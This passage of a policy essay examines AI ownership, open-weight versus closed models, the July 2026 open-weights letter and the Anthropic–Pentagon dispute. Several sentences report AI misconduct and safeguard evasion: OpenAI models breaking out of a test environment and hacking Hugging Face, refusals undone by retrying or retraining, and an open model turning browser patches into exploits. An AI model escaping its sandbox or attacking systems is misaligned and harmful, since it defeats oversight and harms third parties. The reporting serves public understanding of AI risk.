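Brynjolfsson and Hitzig judge ownership by total surplus, whereas Hayek's argument about freedom depends on whether people can turn elsewhere. In the café model, the manager's fallback measures something close to that. If she owns the café, she can keep trading after a quarrel with headquarters, but if headquarters owns both the café and a record of what she knows, she leaves with nothing. With λ at 1.8, she gets $18 for her extra hour under central ownership and $16 under local ownership, so by the model's standard she and the chain are better off under central ownership even though she loses her independence.

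The three parties in the model also choose the ownership arrangement together, so a manager could ask for payment before giving up her café. An independent shopkeeper who is already losing customers to a chain may lack the bargaining power to do so.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig consider more than efficiency. They warn that large firms can spend more on lobbying, and that companies whose AI systems search, summarise and select information for people become gatekeepers of public debate. They add that people may invest less in education if AI makes their skills less valuable, which could weaken democracy. Acemoglu (2023), in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, takes a similar view of whole economies. He thinks AI could in theory make central planning work, but that even benign centralisation has economic and political drawbacks.

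### Cheap AI in small hands

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published discussion of the chapter, the economist Avi Goldfarb points out that knowledge can also move from the centre to local owners. Much of what makes a café franchise work is know-how at headquarters, such as marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already spells out many local decisions. A restaurant owner with powerful AI could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a large company does, and might not need the franchise. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation task.

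In the café model this amounts to raising α. If headquarters can process all ten cafés, raising α from 0.2 to 0.8 lifts the threshold from 1.24 to 1.98, so coordination would have to nearly double the value of effort. AI probably raises both α and K, and perhaps λ as well, and the model does not predict which will rise fastest. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that Goldfarb's argument can hold when headquarters' own knowledge becomes transferable, but they expect central ownership to prevail where coordination matters a lot. They add in their slides that single AI agents have often outperformed complex groups of agents, but that finding is about how to organise software for a task and is weak evidence about who should own a café.

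People are starting more small firms. Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026) reports that US applications to start one-person businesses have risen more than 20% since early 2025, a rise that Nasdaq researchers link to AI, though many applications never become businesses. Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* that after ChatGPT's release, American start-ups whose work could be done by AI cut staff, mostly in junior and implementation roles, but scaled faster. Venture capitalists began making smaller and more frequent investments, which increased the number of new firms.

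Success is less widely spread than entry into the market. In *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists*, Kim and Kang (2026) studied more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new products. Launches rose sharply after ChatGPT came out, mainly because more people launched products alone, but teams still dominated the top of the rankings.

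Makridis's *The Organizational Transmission of AI* draws on surveys of more than 30,000 American employees. By early 2026, just over 40% of senior leaders used AI frequently, about twice the share among employees who manage nobody. This gap could strengthen companies' headquarters before it strengthens their branches, but leaders can use AI often, for example to draft emails, without taking any decisions away from branch managers.

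### The owner missing from the model

The café model covers firms that use AI, with their managers and headquarters, but it leaves out the company that supplies the AI and so doesn't consider who owns the weights and chips. That omission matters to a small owner who rents AI from a single supplier. If AI raises her α from 0.2 to 0.8, she can fall back to 0.2 on the day the supplier closes her account, and a steep price rise could take away much of the gain. She would no longer need the franchise, but she would depend on the AI company. Goldfarb accepts that his argument depends on wide access, which he thinks is likely as long as several developers compete, with open models adding to the pressure. However, economies of scale in training may leave few developers.

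Some AI companies now use Hayek to argue for distributing AI. Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026) cites his 1945 essay for the claim that productive knowledge is local and fleeting, and concludes that AI "must itself be distributed". The company sells a service that lets customers train a model's weights on what they know, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

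Training weights in this way could also help the centre, because it turns some of what a chef knows into a file, which is far easier to move to headquarters than her memory. Thinking Machines argues that her knowledge keeps changing, so any snapshot soon goes out of date and AI has to keep learning from the people who do the work. If that is right, the chef keeps an advantage over anyone who has only last year's file. But a restaurant group could update its model from her kitchen every day. Her position would then depend on whether she owned the file, or could at least take a copy when she left.

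## What open weights spread and what they leave concentrated

A chef who can take her AI model's weights with her when she leaves a restaurant group depends on the group much less than one who can't. A developer that publishes its weights lets anyone take them, and so gives up most of its right to exclude others. But that right is only one of the powers that matter in AI, and the rest stay with whoever already had them.

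### What a downloader gains and what it lacks

A company that rents a closed model depends on the seller, who can alter the model, retire it or close the company's account. The seller may also have to withdraw it. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that US export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks in 2026. By contrast, companies that had downloaded the weights of Moonshot's K3 could keep running it even if Moonshot stopped selling it, as long as they had chips.

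According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, open weights let holders run a model privately, without sending data to its developer, and adapt it to particular tasks. They also give holders a base to build on that no provider can change or withdraw. BOE, a Chinese display maker, built a model for its factories by adding its production-line data to domestic open models, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). AI Singapore adapted Alibaba's Qwen to the languages of Southeast Asia. Both can keep what they built even if the original developers stop publishing models.

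The table sets out who makes the main decisions about each kind of model.

| Decision | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who may run it | The developer | Anyone with enough chips |
| Whether to change or retire a version | The developer | Each holder, for its own copy |
| What to train it on further | The developer, or customers within its limits | Each holder |
| Who gets chip time | Chip owners | Chip owners |
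| Whether to release a successor, and on what terms | The developer | The developer |

The last two rows are the same in both columns. A holder of K3 can train it to do new things but can't recreate it from scratch, because Moonshot didn't release the training data. Moonshot did publish a technical report and some of its software for running large models, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

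Whether a developer also publishes the weights of its next version matters a great deal when models go out of date within a year. Moonshot did publish the weights of K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, in November 2026, though nothing obliged it to. But its licence terms have become stricter. Willison (2026) notes that the licence for K2 only required large commercial users to display the model's name, while K3's added the separate agreement for large hosting companies. The newsletter Interconnected calls the $20 million revenue threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. Another newsletter, Exploring ChatGPT, relays a Reuters report that Moonshot wants up to 30% of revenue in some of these agreements, so although it has given up control over who uses K3, it is trying to keep a share of the revenue from selling it.

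### What it takes to run a copy

To run a model at a useful speed, its holder needs chips with enough fast memory for all the weights. At one byte each, K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 2.8 terabytes, which would require 15 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. At half a byte each, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes and fit on eight of those chips.

Moonshot AI chose the smaller size, in a four-bit format called MXFP4, and trained the model to tolerate the rounding. The format adds an eight-bit scaling factor to every block of 32 weights, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to about 1.49 terabytes. The published files come to 1.56 terabytes, probably because some parts of the model are in a more precise format. They would fill 8.1 chips, so the holder needs nine. Servers usually contain eight, so the holder needs a second server, which fits the vLLM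 team's minimum of sixteen chips for the older generation. Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, with 288 gigabytes each, can hold the model and leave about 740 gigabytes for the conversations in progress.

At the rental prices SemiAnalysis listed, eight B300s would cost between about $158,000 and $210,000 a year. The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends would cost $1.3 million to $1.7 million. A hospital group or a city government could pay that, but a schoolteacher and most small firms could not.

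Small models are a different matter:

| Model | Weights | Size at one byte each | Size at half a byte each | Can run on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 4 billion | 4 GB | 2 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 billion | 120 GB | 60 GB | One 192 GB chip |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | Eight such chips (nine for the actual files) |

K3 has 700 times as many weights as Alibaba's Qwen model. In *What comes next with open models*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert writes that this Qwen model is arguably better than the original ChatGPT. Someone with a laptop can therefore own, and run offline, a model about as good as the one OpenAI's customers had at the end of 2022. Better hardware shortens the lag behind the best models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within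 a year or less (*Open-weight models*). In September 2026, Mozilla compared the best open model for each class of hardware. On an index that combines many tests, the best one for a single server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best one for a single graphics chip scored 23 points below.

Most people will never run K3 themselves, but they can still gain from its release because they can buy access from any of several hosts instead of only from Moonshot. In the terms of Hayek's argument, a large organisation that downloads the weights becomes an owner, while everyone else remains a tenant with more landlords to choose from.

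### How far behind, and who makes them

The value of this choice depends on how good the open models are. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index and uses it to estimate how far the best open model trails the best closed ones. Between January and late May 2026 the average lag was four months, or eight points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had estimated a lag of three months in October 2025. On 1 September, after K3 came out, Mozilla reported a gap of five points on the same index.

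The lag is longer in some skills. In October 2026, Epoch found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), was the best open model at cyber tasks and matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Open models also lagged by about seven months on Epoch's test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

Governments have measured how far open models lag behind closed ones. AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and got as far in the simulated attack as a model less than seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing centre,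 found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of about six months.

Lambert puts the historical gap between open and closed models at 6 to 18 months and expects it to grow. He thinks the closed labs' best improvements barely show up on public tests, and that the next ones will come from fields such as law and health care, where the training material isn't on the public web. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he adds that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with the same score. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge GLM-5.3 and K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Customers who pay Anthropic for those tasks can now switch to open models, but those who need the best model available still depend on closed labs.

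The strongest open models come from a small group of mostly Chinese companies. Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, which runs to November 2026, ranks Moonshot's K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash highest, followed by GLM-5.3 and Inkling 2 Small, the latter from the American company Thinking Machines. If three or four of these companies stopped releasing their weights, later open models would be much weaker.

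Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, but in April 2026 it released Muse Spark only as a service. Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus, though it had published the weights of many earlier Qwen models. In the other direction, Mozilla reported in September that a major US lab had just returned to open weights. People who had downloaded the earlier Llama and Qwen weights kept them, but those models fall further behind with each new generation.

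Money is one reason to expect more closures. Lambert thinks few businesses have a real financial reason to give away a model that costs billions to develop. He expects the makers of open models to consolidate, perhaps sooner than the closed labs, and Chinese open labs to run into funding trouble first.

The supply of future open models also depends partly on the Chinese government, although no government can take back models already released. In a July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging open source, which many observers took as a promise, but he also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, examines the speech and concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two.

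### Who downloads what

The best record of how open models spread comes from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. For most comparisons, they also excluded downloads of models at least a year old, because automatic software keeps fetching old models that nobody really uses.

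Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. Their share then fell sharply, first because thousands of hobbyists began adapting the image generator Stable Diffusion, and later because of Chinese models. Companies' share of downloads fell from 69% up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while individual users' share rose from 17% to 39%. Among models made in the year to August 2025, China had 17.1% of downloads and the United States 15.8%. Concentration started to rise again in 2025, as DeepSeek and Qwen together took 14% of downloads.

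Some of this is the dispersal that classical liberals hope for, but a hobbyist who compresses a DeepSeek model to fit on a laptop and uploads the result can also appear in these figures as an independent developer. The most downloaded developer of the last year, with 16.4% of downloads, was lmstudio-community, a group that mainly repackages other people's models in more convenient formats. Many people couldn't run these models without such groups, but the groups can't replace the companies that train the originals. When Longpre and colleagues trace market shares over time, they instead credit each download to the developer of the base model.

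Download sizes also show how uneven the gains are. The average model downloaded in 2025 had 20.8 billion weights, but the median had only 406 million, small enough to fit easily on a phone. Since 2023, the median had grown by about a quarter and the average about 25-fold. A few users with many chips can use the largest models, while most people download small ones.

The share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Users are getting larger and better models, but less often with the training data they would need to make their own.

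More recent figures suggest much wider use, but they are harder to interpret. People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, cites a ministry's count of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. That can't be compared with the 2.2 billion, which excludes repeat downloads. The newspaper also reports that Chinese models led OpenRouter for 29 consecutive weeks to mid-November 2026. Longpre and colleagues had examined OpenRouter's data but decided against using it, because its users are a limited group and its figures are skewed towards models that people can't easily buy elsewhere. They also cite research that found closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue.

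In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production. Developers most often named the cost of infrastructure or compute as the obstacle.

### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026, some US officials reportedly wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, a group of technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter opposing such restrictions. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft organised the letter and 235 companies signed it, while Axios credits Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with leading it.

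The signatories mainly argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, create competition among developers and among sellers of chips, cloud services and applications, and free customers from depending on a single provider. On safety, they concede that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that many outside researchers will find more flaws than one company can, and that a few closed models would be "a small number of single points of failure". They ask the government for more compute for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets, and no premature restrictions.

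Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign. Three days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied for the company. He wrote that Anthropic had never asked for a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for conquest or repression, and he argued that a ban wouldn't prevent this because the government could keep its models secret. Nor would it stop terrorists or hackers, who are unlikely to be the legitimate American businesses that a ban would restrict. It would protect American AI companies from competition, which he said had never been his goal.

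He asked for three other measures: tighter control of chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on huge numbers of another's answers), and mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

Despite their quarrel, both sides oppose a ban and want targeted legal measures against improper distillation. They disagree about how much distillation is improper, which matters for the spread of AI because distillation transfers some of the abilities of closed models to open ones. Amodei thinks it can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's. Lambert thinks it helps only a bit, and that it is getting harder now that much of what makes a good agent comes from training environments, which labs can hide.

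The signatories and Amodei disagree most about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories think it probably does in cybersecurity. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where a capable model might help somebody make a pandemic virus quickly while a defence takes years.

Each signatory had money at stake. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell the chips that open models run on, and Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent them out. Many of the smaller signatories host open models or build products on them, and the investors who signed own shares in such companies. Google and OpenAI mainly sell closed models, so their signatures are a little more persuasive, but objecting to restrictions did not commit them to publishing anything. Meta had kept Muse Spark closed three months before it signed.

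Anthropic sells only closed models, and cheap open ones push its prices down, so Amodei's opposition to a ban goes against his company's short-term interest. The company's three proposals mostly fit that interest, since all of them would hinder its competitors and testing would make it more expensive to enter the market, though this doesn't settle whether the arguments are right.

The argument continued in August, when David Sacks wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks's side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". Kahn, who quotes the exchange, calls this a false choice. San Francisco, for example, regulates its restaurants strictly and still has more than 3,000.

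Sacks makes a serious point, close to Hayek's, that if a technology gives its holder great power over others, it is dangerous to leave it with one company or government, however well-meaning. But the policy he favours would leave the most capable models with the companies that built them, because nobody proposes to make OpenAI, Google or Anthropic publish their best weights. Open release spreads roughly the capabilities that were at the frontier four to seven months ago. That limits how much the leaders can charge for older capabilities, but not what they can do with the newest ones.

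Supporters of open models won the immediate dispute. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 5 August 2026) reported that the government's voluntary review of advanced models would exclude open models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open models made by US companies.

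### Whether the value moves to the chip owners

Critics of the classical liberal case for open weights can point to the signatures of the chip makers and cloud companies. Even if the model is free, customers have to pay someone to run it, and a few large companies own most of the chips. On this view, open release shifts profit and influence from the labs to the largest cloud companies.

Suppose a lab sells a closed model's answers for $10 a unit, of which $4 pays for chip time and $6 goes to the lab. It then publishes the weights, and several hosts compete until the price falls to about $4. The lab loses its $6, but chip owners still get $4 a unit, so at first the whole gain goes to customers. Chip owners gain too if the lower price increases use. If use triples, so does their income. They also gain if a chip shortage lets them charge more per hour.

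A licence like K3's returns some of the money to the developer. If Moonshot took 30% of a host's revenue, the host would have to charge about $5.71 to cover the $4 of chip time, and Moonshot would receive $1.71.

Chip makers behave as if they expect to gain from open weights. Lambert thinks only Nvidia has a great reason to publish models, because people who build on them buy more of its chips. There is some evidence that customers don't keep all the savings. On 16 August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices 2.3-fold to 4.6-fold, the first list-price increase Mozilla has recorded for an open model. A chip shortage would explain the increase, but so would DeepSeek needing the money.

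The objection is probably right about wealth. It is weaker about power, because closed models run on the same chips, so the chip owners already had the same power over their users. Open release removes the developer as a gatekeeper and adds no new one. It also makes it easier for users to leave a chip owner. A company that runs K3 on Amazon's cloud can take the weights and its own improvements to Microsoft or CoreWeave, or buy a server. A company that has built on Anthropic's Claude can also change clouds, since several sell it, but it can't leave Anthropic without changing models.

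That reply depends on the clouds acting independently, because about eight companies own most of the compute and most of those companies buy from Nvidia. It also leaves out that Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to use their income to buy their own chips. If open models take away much of that income, the hyperscalers will face fewer challengers.

### The power to do harm

The schoolteacher in the town with ten independent landlords is safe because she needs only one of them to house her. But when many people can use an AI model independently, harm becomes more likely, because one person who misuses it can do the damage whatever everyone else does.

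If each holder of a dangerous model has a one in 10,000 chance of using it for a serious attack, the chance of an attack is 0.01% with one holder, about 10% with 1,000 independent holders, and about 63% with 10,000. These numbers are invented, and real holders are not equally likely to be malicious, but any small, constant risk per holder grows in this way as the number of holders increases. Hayek's argument for many owners does not cover this risk, because a factory or a house gives its owner little power to harm strangers far away. He wants many owners so that nobody is at another person's mercy, but that does not show that every dangerous thing should have many owners.

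Open release also removes most of the usual safeguards. AISI explains that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, strengthen its filters and withdraw the model, but permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks but complied when asked again a few times. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, although it resisted some kinds of manipulation better than other Chinese open models.

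Software makers often publish the code that fixes a security flaw before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. In a case Epoch AI published on 29 October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Defenders of open weights answer that the same models also protect people. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change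 its methods in a week and a hospital can't. The letter's signatories add that people can steal or misuse closed models too. That is true, but a company can shut down a closed model when it discovers the misuse.

Each side seems right about a different kind of harm. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same model as attackers and fix a flaw once for everyone, so wide access might help on balance if updates reached people quickly. But a single successful attack with a pandemic virus could kill millions before a vaccine existed, even if thousands of other people with the model were honest. It therefore makes sense to judge models by what they can do, as Amodei proposes, and to test for biological risks with special care. However, a few companies would keep the models that failed the test, so the most dangerous capabilities would also be the most concentrated, which would give Sacks more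 reason to worry.

The lag between open and closed models keeps people who want an alternative to the leading labs dependent on them. AISI sees the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get models of similar strength without safeguards. If the gap shrank to zero, customers could leave the leading labs more easily, but defenders would lose that time to prepare.

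Once a model's weights are published, hardware is the main thing left to control. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model when they publish it, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. The cost of chips is a poor filter because it is a bigger obstacle to small businesses than to attackers. A small business that wants to run K3 all year needs at least $158,000, while an attacker who needs it for eight hours can rent the same server for less than $200. A cloud company could check what its customers run and turn some of them away, which would give it much of the power over users that the developer gave up by publishing the weights.

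## Whether private owners can hold out against the state

If a cloud company or an AI lab can turn customers away, a government can try to dictate which customers it rejects. Friedman thought private wealth checks political power, but it can do this only if owners can refuse the government and stay in business. In 2026 the United States government punished Anthropic for refusing a contract term, then issued an order that took two of the company's models offline for eighteen days. It also asked three labs to stop a line of research.

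### The refused contract terms

In 2024 Anthropic agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Claude on classified systems, for work such as analysing intelligence. The contract ruled out using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that find, track and kill a target without human oversight. The Trump administration kept both limits when it expanded the deal in the summer of 2025 to as much as $200 million. Dean Ball, the main staff author of that administration's AI Action Plan, gave this account on the podcast EconTalk (2026). He said the trouble began that autumn, when Emil Michael, an under-secretary, reviewed the contracts and decided that the department could not accept the limits.

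In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Department of War, ordered his staff to put the phrase "any lawful use" into all the department's AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the later court opinion.

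The difficulty with surveillance was the word "lawful." Ball explained that American agencies can legally buy location data that weather apps collect from people's phones, and that much of national security law does not count this as surveillance. Until recently, agencies had only enough analysts to study a few important targets. AI can do the work of millions of analysts, so a practice that was tolerable when it was slow could become mass surveillance without breaking any law.

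On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth called the company a supply chain risk and declared that no military contractor could do any business with it. Amazon and Google are military contractors, and both rent computing power to Anthropic. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, pointed out that Hegseth's ban, taken literally, would have cut off the compute Anthropic needs to operate. Hegseth was trying to act against Anthropic through the companies it depended on.

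His formal decision of 3 March was narrower. It barred Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, but let contractors use it in their other work. The only earlier use of these powers on public record was against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Challenges under one of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic filed there on 9 March, and on the same day it sued in a federal court in San Francisco to challenge the designation under the other law and the wider bans.

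Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures before her on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 8 April the Washington court refused to do the same. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm, but considered a financial risk to one company less serious than having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

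In her full judgment on 27 August, Lin held that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing Anthropic for its views. She wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* adds that she noticed the Pentagon had kept trying to work with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

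A week later, Michael announced that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported. He was right about the law, though the announcement looked like defiance, since Lin had no authority over the designation under the 2018 act.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The act defines a supply chain risk as the risk that somebody may sabotage a product, or "otherwise manipulate" it, to disrupt or deny its use. Anthropic argued that Congress meant only hostile actors. Judge Gregory Katsas rejected this for the majority. He wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A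 dispute had also arisen over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation that was already under way.

The majority accepted that Anthropic had no bad motive, or at least thought its motive didn't matter. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade association, quotes the majority as caring about "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the act was aimed at deception by "nefarious actors", and that the majority's reading made any contractor a certain risk if it could enforce a restriction the Pentagon found unreasonable.

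On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still pending in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take it, because since 2018 it has overturned three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

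### What the refusal cost

Friedman could cite this case as support. The owner of an important asset refused a state order, kept the asset and went on selling it to everyone else. The director of a state laboratory who refused the same order would quickly have lost his job. A court also struck down the two measures that could have ruined the company, the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors.

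Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), but its revenue kept growing quickly while the label was in force. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, a little over 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic could afford to refuse because nearly all its customers were outside the Pentagon. A small drone maker that sells half its output to the Pentagon could not, and it has now seen what happened to Anthropic. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* describes this effect on other companies as one of Anthropic's arguments for a rehearing.

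The refusal also did little to limit the government. The day after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI disclosed its own contract for classified work. OpenAI said it had ruled out mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, but Endrias and Rozenshtein thought the published wording might amount to little more than "all lawful use". As Ball understood it, OpenAI relied on technical safeguards, training a model that could itself refuse requests, while Anthropic had relied on the contract.

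### Who should decide how the military uses AI

Ball granted, for the sake of argument, that the Pentagon may insist on all lawful uses, but he objected to the punishment. He said a buyer who dislikes a seller's terms can buy from somebody else. Instead, the government set out to destroy a company that would not accept its terms, which he called "a kind of usurpation of private property". He doubted that Microsoft would have become the company it is if the Pentagon had banned Windows from all its contractors' military work in the early 1990s.

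This is a dispute about property even though nobody took the weights. Property includes residual control rights, and "any lawful use" would have moved almost all of those rights from Anthropic to the Pentagon. Ball's position is therefore close to Frazier's Lockean reading of the same dispute.

Ball also thinks American companies lose foreign buyers' trust when they become tools of the state. Foreign buyers distrust large Chinese technology companies because they assume these companies serve the military. When Ball worked in government, he told foreign officials worried about American elections to think of themselves as doing business with Microsoft, which was steadier than American politics. That answer stops working if Washington can direct Microsoft. He expects much of the government's pressure on companies to be informal, which makes it very hard to challenge in court. Anthropic, for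 example, has alleged that officials telephoned its customers and urged them to leave.

The government argues that a supplier should not set military policy. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, the only group to file a brief for the government in Washington, said a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he said it should not become part of military systems while keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations. Voters can remove a president, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic.

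This argument is stronger than Hegseth's language made it sound. In September 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk to extend his Starlink satellite service so that its naval drones could reach the Russian fleet at Sevastopol. He declined, so one businessman decided a question of military strategy in a war between two countries. Katsas had a similar worry about AI models shutting down unexpectedly during an operation. Even Endrias and Rozenshtein, who thought the designation unlawful, conceded that a supplier able to restrict its product during a war is a single point of failure.

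They answered that the Pentagon could decline to renew the contract. That would have fully addressed the government's worry about reliability. The label that survives goes a little further by also keeping Claude out of contractors' military work, but that follows fairly naturally from the same worry. The worry doesn't explain why the Treasury should stop using Claude or why Amazon should stop renting chips to Anthropic.

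### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and far fewer users. Officials feared that hostile users could bypass Fable's safeguards and use it to find weaknesses in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

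The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. To block only foreigners, it would have had to determine the nationality of every user, including people who used Claude through another company's software, and lock out its own foreign staff.

In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It ended the controls on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, assign its own teams to work on the government's concerns, and develop a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating how serious a bypass is. Anthropic presented these as its own plans, but it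 announced them as the controls ended, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic fought the Pentagon in court for months but reached an agreement with the Commerce Department in eighteen days. The Pentagon could withhold only its own business and its contractors' military work, while the Commerce Department could stop sales to everyone, even though it owned none of the weights or chips. Having millions of customers largely protects a company against losing one of them, but not against a regulator who can cut off all of them at once.

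### The NSA's request

In the second half of 2026 the labs told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, asked them to pause. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether all of them did. A Reuters report, published in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites two unnamed sources who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused, Anthropic in October and Google in November. The public learned of the request in December.

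The NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work of this kind and let the agency see any important finding first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

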